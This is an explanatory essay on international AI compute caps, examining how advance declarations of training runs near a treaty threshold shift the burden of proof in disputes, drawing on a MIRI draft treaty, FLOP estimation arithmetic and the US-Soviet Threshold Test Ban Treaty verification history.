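# How prior declarations shift the burden of proof in disputes over AI training runs near a compute cap

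## The compute cap, the reporting tier and the meaning of burden of proof

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some proposed international AI treaties combine the cap with a lower limit, called the reporting tier. A training run (the process that produces a model) between the two limits is lawful, but the state where it takes place must declare it to the treaty body and report how much computation it involves.

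This duty matters most when states are in dispute. Suppose one state suspects a rival of a training run above the cap. An accuser ordinarily has to prove the accusation, but here most of the evidence is on computers in the rival's territory. If the rival has already declared a figure for the run, the accuser can compare that figure with whatever evidence it has and ask the rival to explain any gap. How far the declaration shifts the burden of proof is debatable, partly because lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing.

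The main example of a two-tier treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written article by article, with the United States and China as its first governing members. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

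### Counting training compute

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what a model produces from a given input. Training adjusts these numbers while large amounts of text or other data pass through the model. The training compute of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

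Engineers have two standard ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the rate it could reach if it never had to wait for data from memory or results from other chips. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 as their reference chip, whose peak speed is 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice chips do wait, so a training run achieves only a share of peak speed, called its utilisation. For large runs this is often between 30 and 50 per cent.

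A thousand H100s running at full utilisation for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty sets its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, so this run would be legal at 35 per cent utilisation, where the total is about 9 × 10²³, but not at 40 per cent, where it is slightly over 10²⁴.

The other estimate starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs roughly two operations with each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. The formula counts only "active" parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model with 10 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10²³ FLOP,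 the same as the thousand chips at 35 per cent.

So a single run has two compute totals that should agree, but they rely on different information. An outsider may be able to count chips or monitor a building's power supply, but the parameter count, token count and true utilisation are in the developer's records.

Neither formula settles every question of counting. The second leaves out some operations, such as those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other. It also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model generates a great deal of material and learns from its scores, and a counting rule has to specify whether generating that material counts. The draft does account for developers using shorter, less precise numbers to save time, by taking either the raw count of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. MIRI's *Considerations for setting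 the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that ambiguities in FLOP accounting remain and that the thresholds need more precise definitions.

### The two tiers in the example agreement

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. The reporting tier begins at 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. The declaration band between them spans a factor of a hundred. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight or approval.

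Inside the band, the state must report a run before it starts and estimate its total FLOP, even if a private company does the training. The draft also requires on-site inspectors from both the United States and China to approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body may monitor it and order a pause. The middle tier is in effect a licensing system that includes a declaration. A weaker treaty could keep the declaration and drop the licence, and the argument about burden of proof would still apply, because it depends only on having the estimate on file.

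The amount of compute a run used is not always enough to determine whether it was lawful. Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training, has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, and the draft treats all training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training. The technical body may also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including some for runs above the cap.

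These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of two near-frontier models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have forbidden both. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and the treaty bodies could change them later. All three were unchanged as of May 2026, when MIRI published its *Summary* of the agreement.

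A developer could cross the reporting tier on hardware that no inspector watches. The draft requires states to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, so a cluster of exactly 16 may stay outside. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days at full utilisation to reach the cap; at 40 per cent, they would need five years. The reporting tier is a hundred times lower, so the same chips would reach it in about a week at full utilisation, or in 18 days at 40 per cent. For such runs, the treaty depends heavily on the developer's willingness to declare them.

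MIRI's stated reason for monitoring the band is to let inspectors check that each run uses only approved training methods, so that nobody gains from forbidden research into better algorithms. This has little to do with later disputes, so any effect on the burden of proof would be a further benefit. The threshold is high enough to exclude hobbyists.

Because the cap is a number, the parties don't have to argue about what counts as a "dangerous" training run. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits pre-empt such disputes over vaguer language, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons rather than banning "large" tests. The parties can still disagree about whether a particular run exceeded the cap, and then it matters who has to prove what.

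### What "burden of proof" means

A dispute over the deposit on a rented flat can illustrate the legal terms. The landlord wants to keep the deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The tenant says the stain was there when he moved in.

The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence on a point or lose that point. If the landlord brings no photograph, invoice or witness, her claim fails without the tenant having to answer it.

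The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the point undecided. If both sides bring photographs and the adjudicator still cannot tell how old the stain is, the landlord loses, because she had to prove the claim.

The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be, which is separate from the burden of proof. The adjudicator may need to find only that the tenant more likely than not spilled the wine, but a criminal court trying him for deliberate damage would need to be sure of his guilt.

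A *presumption* is a rule that requires the decision-maker to accept one fact once another is proved, usually until the other side rebuts it. If the landlord proves that she posted a letter to the right address, the law may assume that it arrived unless the tenant shows otherwise. The MIRI draft makes a similar assumption about the aim of unauthorised development that breaks the draft's limits.

An *adverse inference* is a decision-maker's conclusion, in a particular case, that evidence a party withheld would have hurt that party. If the landlord commissioned a report on the flat before the tenancy and now refuses to show it, the adjudicator may conclude that the report mentions the stain. No rule requires that conclusion, and a good reason for the refusal could defeat it.

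"Shifting the burden of proof" can mean a small change or a large one, depending on which burden moves. The duty to produce evidence may pass back and forth as each side answers the other. The burden of persuasion usually stays with whoever makes the claim, and moving it changes who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

If the landlord and the tenant had both signed an inventory on the first day describing the carpet as clean, the landlord could point to the inventory and the stain, and the tenant would have to explain how the stain got there.

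### The claim and its three premises

The claim about training runs is that a declaration works like the inventory. It rests on three premises:

1. A declaration puts a figure for the run on record before any dispute arises.
2. Other states, or the treaty body, can observe things about the run that they can compare with that figure.
3. The declaring state holds the detailed records, so others can fairly ask it to explain a difference.

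If all three premises hold, an accuser who shows a significant difference shifts the burden of production to the declarant, which must then answer. A further argument is needed for the larger shift, in which the declarant should also lose if its answer leaves the matter unsettled.

A declared compute figure means little unless the developer can predict it. MIRI holds that training compute "can be accurately estimated before training even begins", which is plausible for ordinary training because the developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data. Compute is harder to predict when the developer may extend, restart or abandon a run depending on results. An honest forecast can turn out wrong, and two honest parties may count the same run differently if the counting rules are unclear.

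MIRI lists as one advantage of FLOP thresholds that outsiders can verify a total by monitoring the chips. In the example of the thousand H100s, however, an observer who knows the number of chips and that the run lasted 30 days, but not the utilisation, cannot tell whether the run stayed under the cap. If the state had declared 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same observations would imply a utilisation of about 12 per cent, which is unusually low and would call for an explanation.

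The declaration does not turn the accuser's evidence into proof of a breach. The chips may have stood idle for half the month, or the run may have used 9 × 10²³ FLOP, in which case the state filed a false figure but still respected the cap. The accuser has good grounds for a question, and if the state gives no good answer, the most natural finding is that its declaration was wrong. Concluding that the run was prohibited takes a further step.

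Those who think it fair to demand an explanation usually argue that the party with the records can answer easily, while its accuser may be unable to answer at all. The draft already puts some of this burden on the state before a run begins, since the technical body may request further documents and may refuse a run if the state gives the body's staff too little access to the data. The argument against is that training records contain commercial and military secrets, and a rival could raise one small discrepancy after another to see them. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan.

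Under the draft, an Executive Council may arbitrate a dispute after the accused state has had five days to respond. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so on a plain reading neither could formally lose a case without agreeing to lose it. In a dispute between those two, the burden of proof would matter less for the verdict than for what each government, and the states watching, felt entitled to believe and do next.

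### Where matters stand in late 2026

The MIRI agreement remains a proposal, and its drafters say the political will for it does not exist. The United States and China have begun something much looser. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

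US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That resembles a reporting tier, but for incidents rather than training runs. The experts in the VOA article did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive AI governance.

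Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent after the meeting, they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute or a duty to declare training runs. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

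However, a duty to declare could come before a cap. MIRI sketches a gradual route to its treaty in which the United States and China set up secure channels between senior officials and, at the same stage, notify each other before major training runs. September's incident channel looks like a modest version of those secure channels. Negotiations over verifiable limits on training would come later, and by then each side could already have a record of the other's declared figures.

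## Proving a breach of the cap when nothing was declared

Without a declared figure, an accuser has to gather all its evidence from outside the country it accuses. It must show that a training run took place, that the accused state or someone under its jurisdiction was responsible, and that the run's total compute passed the cap. An accuser might prove that a building is full of AI chips but not that anyone trained a model there, since companies also use these chips to run finished models for customers.

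### What an accuser can see

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, enough to spot specialised cooling units or lorries delivering equipment. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat that chips give off, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider a particularly promising way to find hidden data centres. Such images help establish that a facility exists and roughly how big it is, but they reveal very little about what the chips are computing.

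Power use is a closer measure of computation. Analysts can convert a data centre's known energy supply into a rough number of operations. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may catch only large violations, and that the conversion needs more research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from other work when a state is trying to hide the training.

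Customs and payment records show where chips went and who bought them, which helps establish who was responsible. But they only establish what a buyer could do with the chips. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. For a run spread out this way, an accuser would have to show that the sites worked together, and each site may have stayed under the cap on its own.

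A whistleblower could testify about all three parts of the accusation. An engineer who worked on the run may know who ordered it, how large the model was and how much data it was trained on. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim. But getting the testimony out is difficult, and so is persuading other governments to believe it when the accused state denies everything. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, but the accused state would have to permit them.

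Several weak sources of evidence can support each other. However, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states cannot reliably verify compliance with AI rules using only evidence they gather without the other side's cooperation.

Several of the methods also work best when there is already a statement to check. As a precedent for monitoring energy, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected the growth figures were too high. For satellite images, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses such images to assess what states have told it about their nuclear activities. A surge in chip imports is most suspicious when it far exceeds what a country's declared data centres need.

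### A month of 1,024 chips

Suppose analysts conclude that a data centre in a rival state holds 1,024 H100 chips and that all of them were busy for 31 days. Suppose also that an informant has convinced everyone that the work was a single training run. The rival has declared nothing. The most the chips could have done is:

1,024 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2,678,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

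This figure is well over the cap of 10²⁴, but the analysts still have to multiply it by utilisation, which they don't know. If utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the run used between 5.4 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the cap. The run was legal if utilisation stayed below about 37 per cent and illegal if it was higher, and utilisation on either side of that threshold would be ordinary. Narrowing the utilisation estimate to 30 to 50 per cent gives 8.1 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which still includes the cap.

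Even perfect knowledge of the chips and the dates would not always settle whether a run had breached the cap. These chips would reach the cap in 19 days at 60 per cent utilisation and in 57 days at 20 per cent. The analysts could therefore clear any run shorter than 19 days and find a breach in any run longer than 57, but they could not decide cases in between. In practice, they would also be unsure of the number of chips, and an error of 20 per cent either way would widen the range of estimated compute to between 4.3 × 10²³ and 2.0 × 10²⁴.

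Even if the accuser only had to show that a breach was more likely than not, the verdict would depend on an assumption about the accused state's engineering that the accuser cannot check. If every utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent is equally likely, the chance that the run passed the cap is about 58 per cent, and the accuser wins. But if the accused state persuades the adjudicator that 50 per cent is a more realistic maximum utilisation, the chance falls to 44 per cent and the accuser loses.

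### Why the accused state cannot easily clear itself

A state wrongly accused of breaching the cap may struggle to prove its innocence. Harack and colleagues describe an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims, by which they mean a difficulty with evidence rather than a legal rule. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Showing that no other research team exists is likewise much harder than giving a convincing account of what one team has been doing. Publishing a law against large training runs doesn't prove compliance either, because the government might have secretly ordered someone to ignore it.

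How hard it is for the state to rebut an accusation depends on what the accuser alleges. If the allegation concerns the 1,024 chips, the state could open the building's records and show that utilisation was 25 per cent. But even complete records from one building cannot disprove a claim that the state trained a model above the cap at some unspecified location.

The state could try to account for every chip it owns. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can link to permitted activities, the less remains for anything else. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method, in which data centres keep a register of what their chips do and then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

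With a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the accounts would have to be nearly complete. If a state with 100,000 H100s can account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 1,000 are almost enough to repeat the run in the example. Over a full year at 60 per cent utilisation, 54 chips would reach the cap, so the state would have to account for about 99.95 per cent of its chips to rule out a single year-long breach. The total would not include any chips the state had made in secret, although Harack and colleagues note that secret production would compete with known production for money and skilled people.

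This is a good reason not to simply reverse the burden of persuasion. If an accused state had to prove that it had trained nothing above the cap, a rival could win almost any case just by accusing it. But leaving the whole burden on the accuser rewards the state that hides the most. According to Harack and colleagues, verification in practice usually begins with declared sites and activities, because they are limited in number and each declaration is a definite claim that inspectors can check. Inspectors then look separately for what the declarations left out.

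### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long argument of this kind about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). The treaty limited the yield of each test, meaning the energy the explosion releases, to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

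They based the accusations on seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that analysts first worked out the magnitude of an explosion from the waves and then used a formula to turn the magnitude into a yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction allowed for differences in geology. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada. Anyone who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield of the Kazakh explosion.

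American scientists had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. The formula is logarithmic, so an error in the bias correction multiplies every estimate from the same site by the same factor, which was 3.75 for Longshot.

The best remedy was to learn the true yields of some Soviet tests and adjust the formula to fit. An early protocol to the treaty would have required each side to supply yields for two tests in every geologically distinct testing area, but this exchange had to wait for ratification, which the United States did not pursue. The two countries exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

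Once the limit applied, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. They wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, but this caution raised the risk of false accusations. If the bias in Kazakhstan had been as large as the one in Alaska, correcting for half of it on the magnitude scale would have left every estimate at almost twice the true yield.

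Choosing a correction therefore also meant choosing who should benefit from doubt. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected to making any correction at all. It argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction instead of confronting Moscow, and that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly became legal. The think tank also found it suspicious that most of the apparent breaches came from one area, Shagan River in Kazakhstan. That pattern would fit repeated cheating and an error caused by the local rock equally well.

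Independent seismologists mostly took the second view. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failing to allow properly for geology had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. The usual yield estimates relied on seismic waves that pass through the Earth's interior. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* checked these estimates for tests between 1976 and 1982 using waves that travel along the surface, and confirmed a large bias.

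Even with a good correction, the estimates remained uncertain by about a factor of two. If the Soviet Union tested a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of American measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, so some lawful tests near the limit were bound to look illegal. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than the expected scatter in the measurements.

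From 1981 the US government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 a congressional committee asked the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to explain the finding. He replied that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". He had reversed the burden of persuasion by treating a breach as probable because nobody could prove compliance.

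Van der Vink and Paine supported a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) is more guarded. After some 278 Soviet nuclear explosions since the limit took effect, the committee ruled out any major violation but could not decide between full compliance and a few slight breaches. It thought this uncertainty was itself enough reason to negotiate stricter verification.

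### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The two governments tried to settle the technical argument by measuring explosions together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help their diplomats, and the governments agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment the following year. Each country would explode one device, the Americans in Nevada and the Soviets at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and scientists from both countries would measure both yields on site.

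President Reagan's government favoured a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. The engineers use the rate at which the cable shortens to calculate the speed of the shock wave, and from that they estimate the yield. The administration put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, but van der Vink and Paine argue that well-calibrated seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could have done about as well.

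When the Americans exploded their device in August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the 150-kiloton limit. The chief American negotiator said the true yield was clearly below 150 kilotons and that neither side had a problem with the result. The Soviet news agency TASS enjoyed the irony, but reported that Soviet seismic equipment had measured 140 kilotons, "as planned". A measurement slightly over the limit did little harm when both sides knew the circumstances of the test and the excess was within the method's known error. Similar measurements of Soviet tests, made from thousands of miles away, had led to years of accusations.

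Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but the rights to inspect and measure began much lower:

| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the test site and collect its own data on the conditions of the test |
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave next to the explosion, and record seismic waves at stations inside the country; it could still inspect the site if it chose not to measure the shock wave |

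Every June, each government had to state how many tests above 35 kilotons and above 50 kilotons it planned for the following year. At least 200 days before a test that qualified for verification, it had to give the planned date, the location, the depth of the hole and the type of rock, and say whether the planned yield exceeded either level. The other side had 20 days to say whether it would inspect or measure. Until a year after the test, it could also ask for clarification of anything in the notice, and the testing government had to answer within 30 days.

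If a country planned few tests above 50 kilotons, the other could instead measure some of its largest tests below that size, up to two a year at first. This gave analysts a continuing supply of reliable measurements for improving their estimates from seismic waves alone.

The lower levels also made cheating harder. The Senate committee explained that a country disguising a large explosion now had to make it look like about 35 kilotons, rather than 150, to avoid inspectors altogether. The committee admitted that the United States would find it harder to detect breaches of the 35- and 50-kiloton levels than of the 150-kiloton limit, and that small breaches of the limit might still go unproved. It still considered the new arrangement sufficient, because concealing a large violation would take a long, expensive and risky effort.

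The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. There is less evidence of how the protocol would have worked in a dispute. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used its new rights under the protocol on a Soviet test.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

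The American analysts and the analysts watching the 1,024 chips have much the same problem. Both can observe something related to the quantity the treaty limits, but they have to multiply it by a factor they cannot observe, and reasonable values of that factor put the result on either side of the limit. The reporting tier also resembles the protocol's lower levels. Even at 20 per cent utilisation, 1,024 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 14 hours, so a developer who wanted to avoid declaring a month-long run on them would have to conceal nearly all of it. Without the reporting tier, the developer would only have to keep the apparent total below the cap.

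The nuclear case was easier in other respects. Seismic stations all over the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet Union tested at known sites on its own territory, so only the size of a test was in question. Nobody had to prove that a test had happened or who was responsible, whereas a training run produces no signal that would settle those questions.

Calibration also helps less with compute. The geology of a test site stays the same, so a few known yields can improve the estimates for every later test there. Utilisation depends on the model, the software and how often the chips break down or wait for data. It can differ between two runs in the same building, so proof that a developer achieved 35 per cent in March doesn't prove that it did so in June.

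The uncertainty would also be less of a deterrent than it was in nuclear testing. A country planning an illegal test could not know whether seismic error would make the explosion look larger or smaller. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 200-kiloton test might look like 250 kilotons rather than 150. A developer with 1,024 chips can calculate the same range as its observers and also knows its own utilisation. If it finishes at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it can be fairly confident that nobody could prove a breach from the number of chips and days alone.

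Small or isolated breaches might also matter more for AI training than for nuclear testing. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic monitoring partly because they thought one undetected test over the limit would bring little military advantage, while a sustained programme would show up in the measurements. The treaty's accompanying documents allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. But one prohibited training run produces a model that its owner can copy and use indefinitely, and there may be no second run to reveal a pattern.

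Advance notice that a nuclear test's planned yield was above 35 or 50 kilotons was useful on its own, because observers could then go and measure the yield. Notice that a training run will exceed 10²² FLOP would be much less useful to analysts. Without inspectors or monitoring equipment in the data centre, they would also need the run's expected total compute and enough detail about the chips, schedule and model to check it.

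## What a declaration contains and what it commits its author to

Total compute is the product of several numbers, so a state that declares only the total can later adjust any of those numbers to fit the evidence. Suppose the state with 1,024 H100s had declared its month-long run in advance, giving only the total of 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If observers later saw the chips busy for 45 days, the state could say that utilisation had been only 21 per cent, which would be consistent with the declared total. If it had also declared a utilisation of 30 per cent, it could not say this without correcting its declaration.

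Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues names three things that a state must report before a run: all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend a longer list. They wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to help apply the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their list has five items:

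- the chips and other hardware for each phase of training
- the expected utilisation and number format
- the method behind the compute estimate, with its assumptions
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with milestones and an expected finishing date

Taking the two lists together, a declaration for the example run might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site and chips | One named data centre; 1,024 H100s, with serial numbers |
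| Dates | 31 days from 1 March, 35 at most |
| Number format | 16-bit |
| Expected utilisation | 30 per cent |
| Active parameters | 9 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion |
| Code and data | Open to inspectors at the site |
| Estimated total | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

### What each field rules out

**Site and chips.** By naming the site, the state concedes that a training run took place and who was responsible for it, both of which an outside accuser would struggle to prove. Listing the chips' serial numbers makes it harder for the state to claim later that some of them were somewhere else. The draft treaty puts this information in a separate register of monitored clusters. States must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. But a month-long run could start and finish between two updates, so the state also has to list the chips for the run in that run's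 declaration.

**Dates.** A state that declared a maximum of 35 days has to explain what the chips are doing if they are still drawing full power on day 40. The maximum matters more than the expected end date. At 30 per cent utilisation the run adds about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day and would pass the cap on the 39th day, so a declared maximum of 60 days would commit the state to very little.

The declaration should state the number format because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With the same chips, dates and utilisation, an 8-bit run would come to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the cap. Once the state has declared 16-bit training, it cannot choose whichever peak speed gives the more convenient total. It should also declare its counting rule. Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whereas the draft treaty sometimes converts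 to 16-bit operations. The two rules give the same total for 8-bit training, but for 32-bit training the treaty's total would be twice as high if one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones.

**Expected utilisation** is the number that analysts lacked when the run was undeclared. The developer predicts it from small trial runs, so the state can fairly say that the prediction turned out wrong. Broken chips are a weaker excuse for very low utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent when Meta trained Llama 3. They would have developers declare an expected failure rate too.

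The **parameter and token counts** give a second way to calculate the total, since 6 × 9 billion × 15 trillion is also 8.1 × 10²³. This simple formula is usually close enough. For the largest Llama 3.1 model it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The parameter count is hard to revise afterwards because the treaty body can ask for the finished model and count its parameters. The token count is less certain because a developer may use the same data more than once, so 15 trillion training tokens could be 7.5 trillion tokens of text used twice. Even a state that hands over all its data therefore has to declare how many times the developer will go through it.

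**Code and data.** The code specifies how many steps the training will take and how much data each step uses, which determines the token count. With the code and data, inspectors could also repeat part of the run. But code and data are among the things developers least want a rival to see. Under the draft treaty, the technical body's staff get supervised access, what they look at is logged, and inspectors may not take data away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that developers declare even more, including the model itself and intermediate results, but only through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

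The **estimated total** is the only field that can be compared directly with the cap, so the declaration has to make clear what the total includes. Erben and colleagues leave out failed experiments and abandoned branches of a run. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings if they update a model's parameters. Suppose the developer spent 3 × 10²³ FLOP on such a search before its final run. The first method would put its total under the cap, but the second might put it at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state that declares its method in advance cannot switch later, although it may have chosen the method that suits it.

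### Declaring before, during and after a run

How much a developer knows about a run depends on how far it has got. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which its knowledge improves. Their timings are approximate and describe the largest models:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model and the most compute it could use |
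| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Approximate parameter count and amount of data |
| Trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | Settings, and a compute estimate based on tests |
| Committing resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of the real run |
| End of training | Usually after 2 to 6 months | The final compute total |

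One recommendation is to notify the authorities when the developer commits its resources, because by then its estimate of the run's compute is fairly reliable and it has not yet used most of that compute. The draft treaty requires only that the report arrive before the run starts. Much earlier notice would make the estimates worse. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests required 200 days' notice, but a developer may still be planning its data centre 200 days before a training run.

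Even a good advance estimate binds a state less than a final figure does, because a forecast can be wrong even if the state made it honestly and carefully. If the example run ends at 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the state can say that utilisation turned out to be 35 per cent. Once the run is over, the developer has measured its utilisation and counted its training steps, so a state that reports 8.1 × 10²³ when the true total is 9.5 × 10²³ has either made a mistake or lied.

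The developer chooses the chips, the number format and the size of the model, so a state can fairly be held to its advance declaration of these from the start. Utilisation, duration and total compute depend partly on how the run goes, so their declared values are less firm.

The state also files the advance estimate before anyone has watched the run, so it cannot adjust that estimate to match what observers saw, as it could with a final figure. A treaty would therefore do well to require both figures and an explanation of the difference. Article IV does not expressly require a final figure. The technical body could request one, but a state could treat the request as an accusation, so it would be better to require the figure routinely.

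Reports during the run would show whether it was keeping to the forecast. Erben and colleagues think logs for each chip would be unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some hardware fails about every half hour. They suggest accepting averages instead. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,024 chips would have a failure about every two days, so detailed logs look practical for runs below the cap.

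A developer may keep updating the same model indefinitely, so that its training has no clear end. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the authorities when it commits to a programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. A treaty would also need to set dates for reporting the running total, since there would be no final total to report.

### Updates and corrections

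The draft treaty lets the technical body approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the state must report any of these changes when it makes them. The draft does not define "small", and it has no separate rule for a compute estimate that turns out to be wrong.

The treaty would first have to say how large a difference requires an update. A state should not have to file a new declaration every time utilisation moves from 30 to 31 per cent. But at 37 per cent the example run would be at the cap, so a tolerance of a quarter either way would be too generous for a run this large. The treaty could reduce the permitted difference as the declared total gets closer to 10²⁴.

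Reporting deadlines have to be short for the same reason. The example run is planned to last 31 days, and it would pass the cap if it continued for about another week. If the state had a month to report an extension, the report could arrive after the breach. An extension that brings a run close to the cap should probably need new approval, because the inspectors approved a smaller run.

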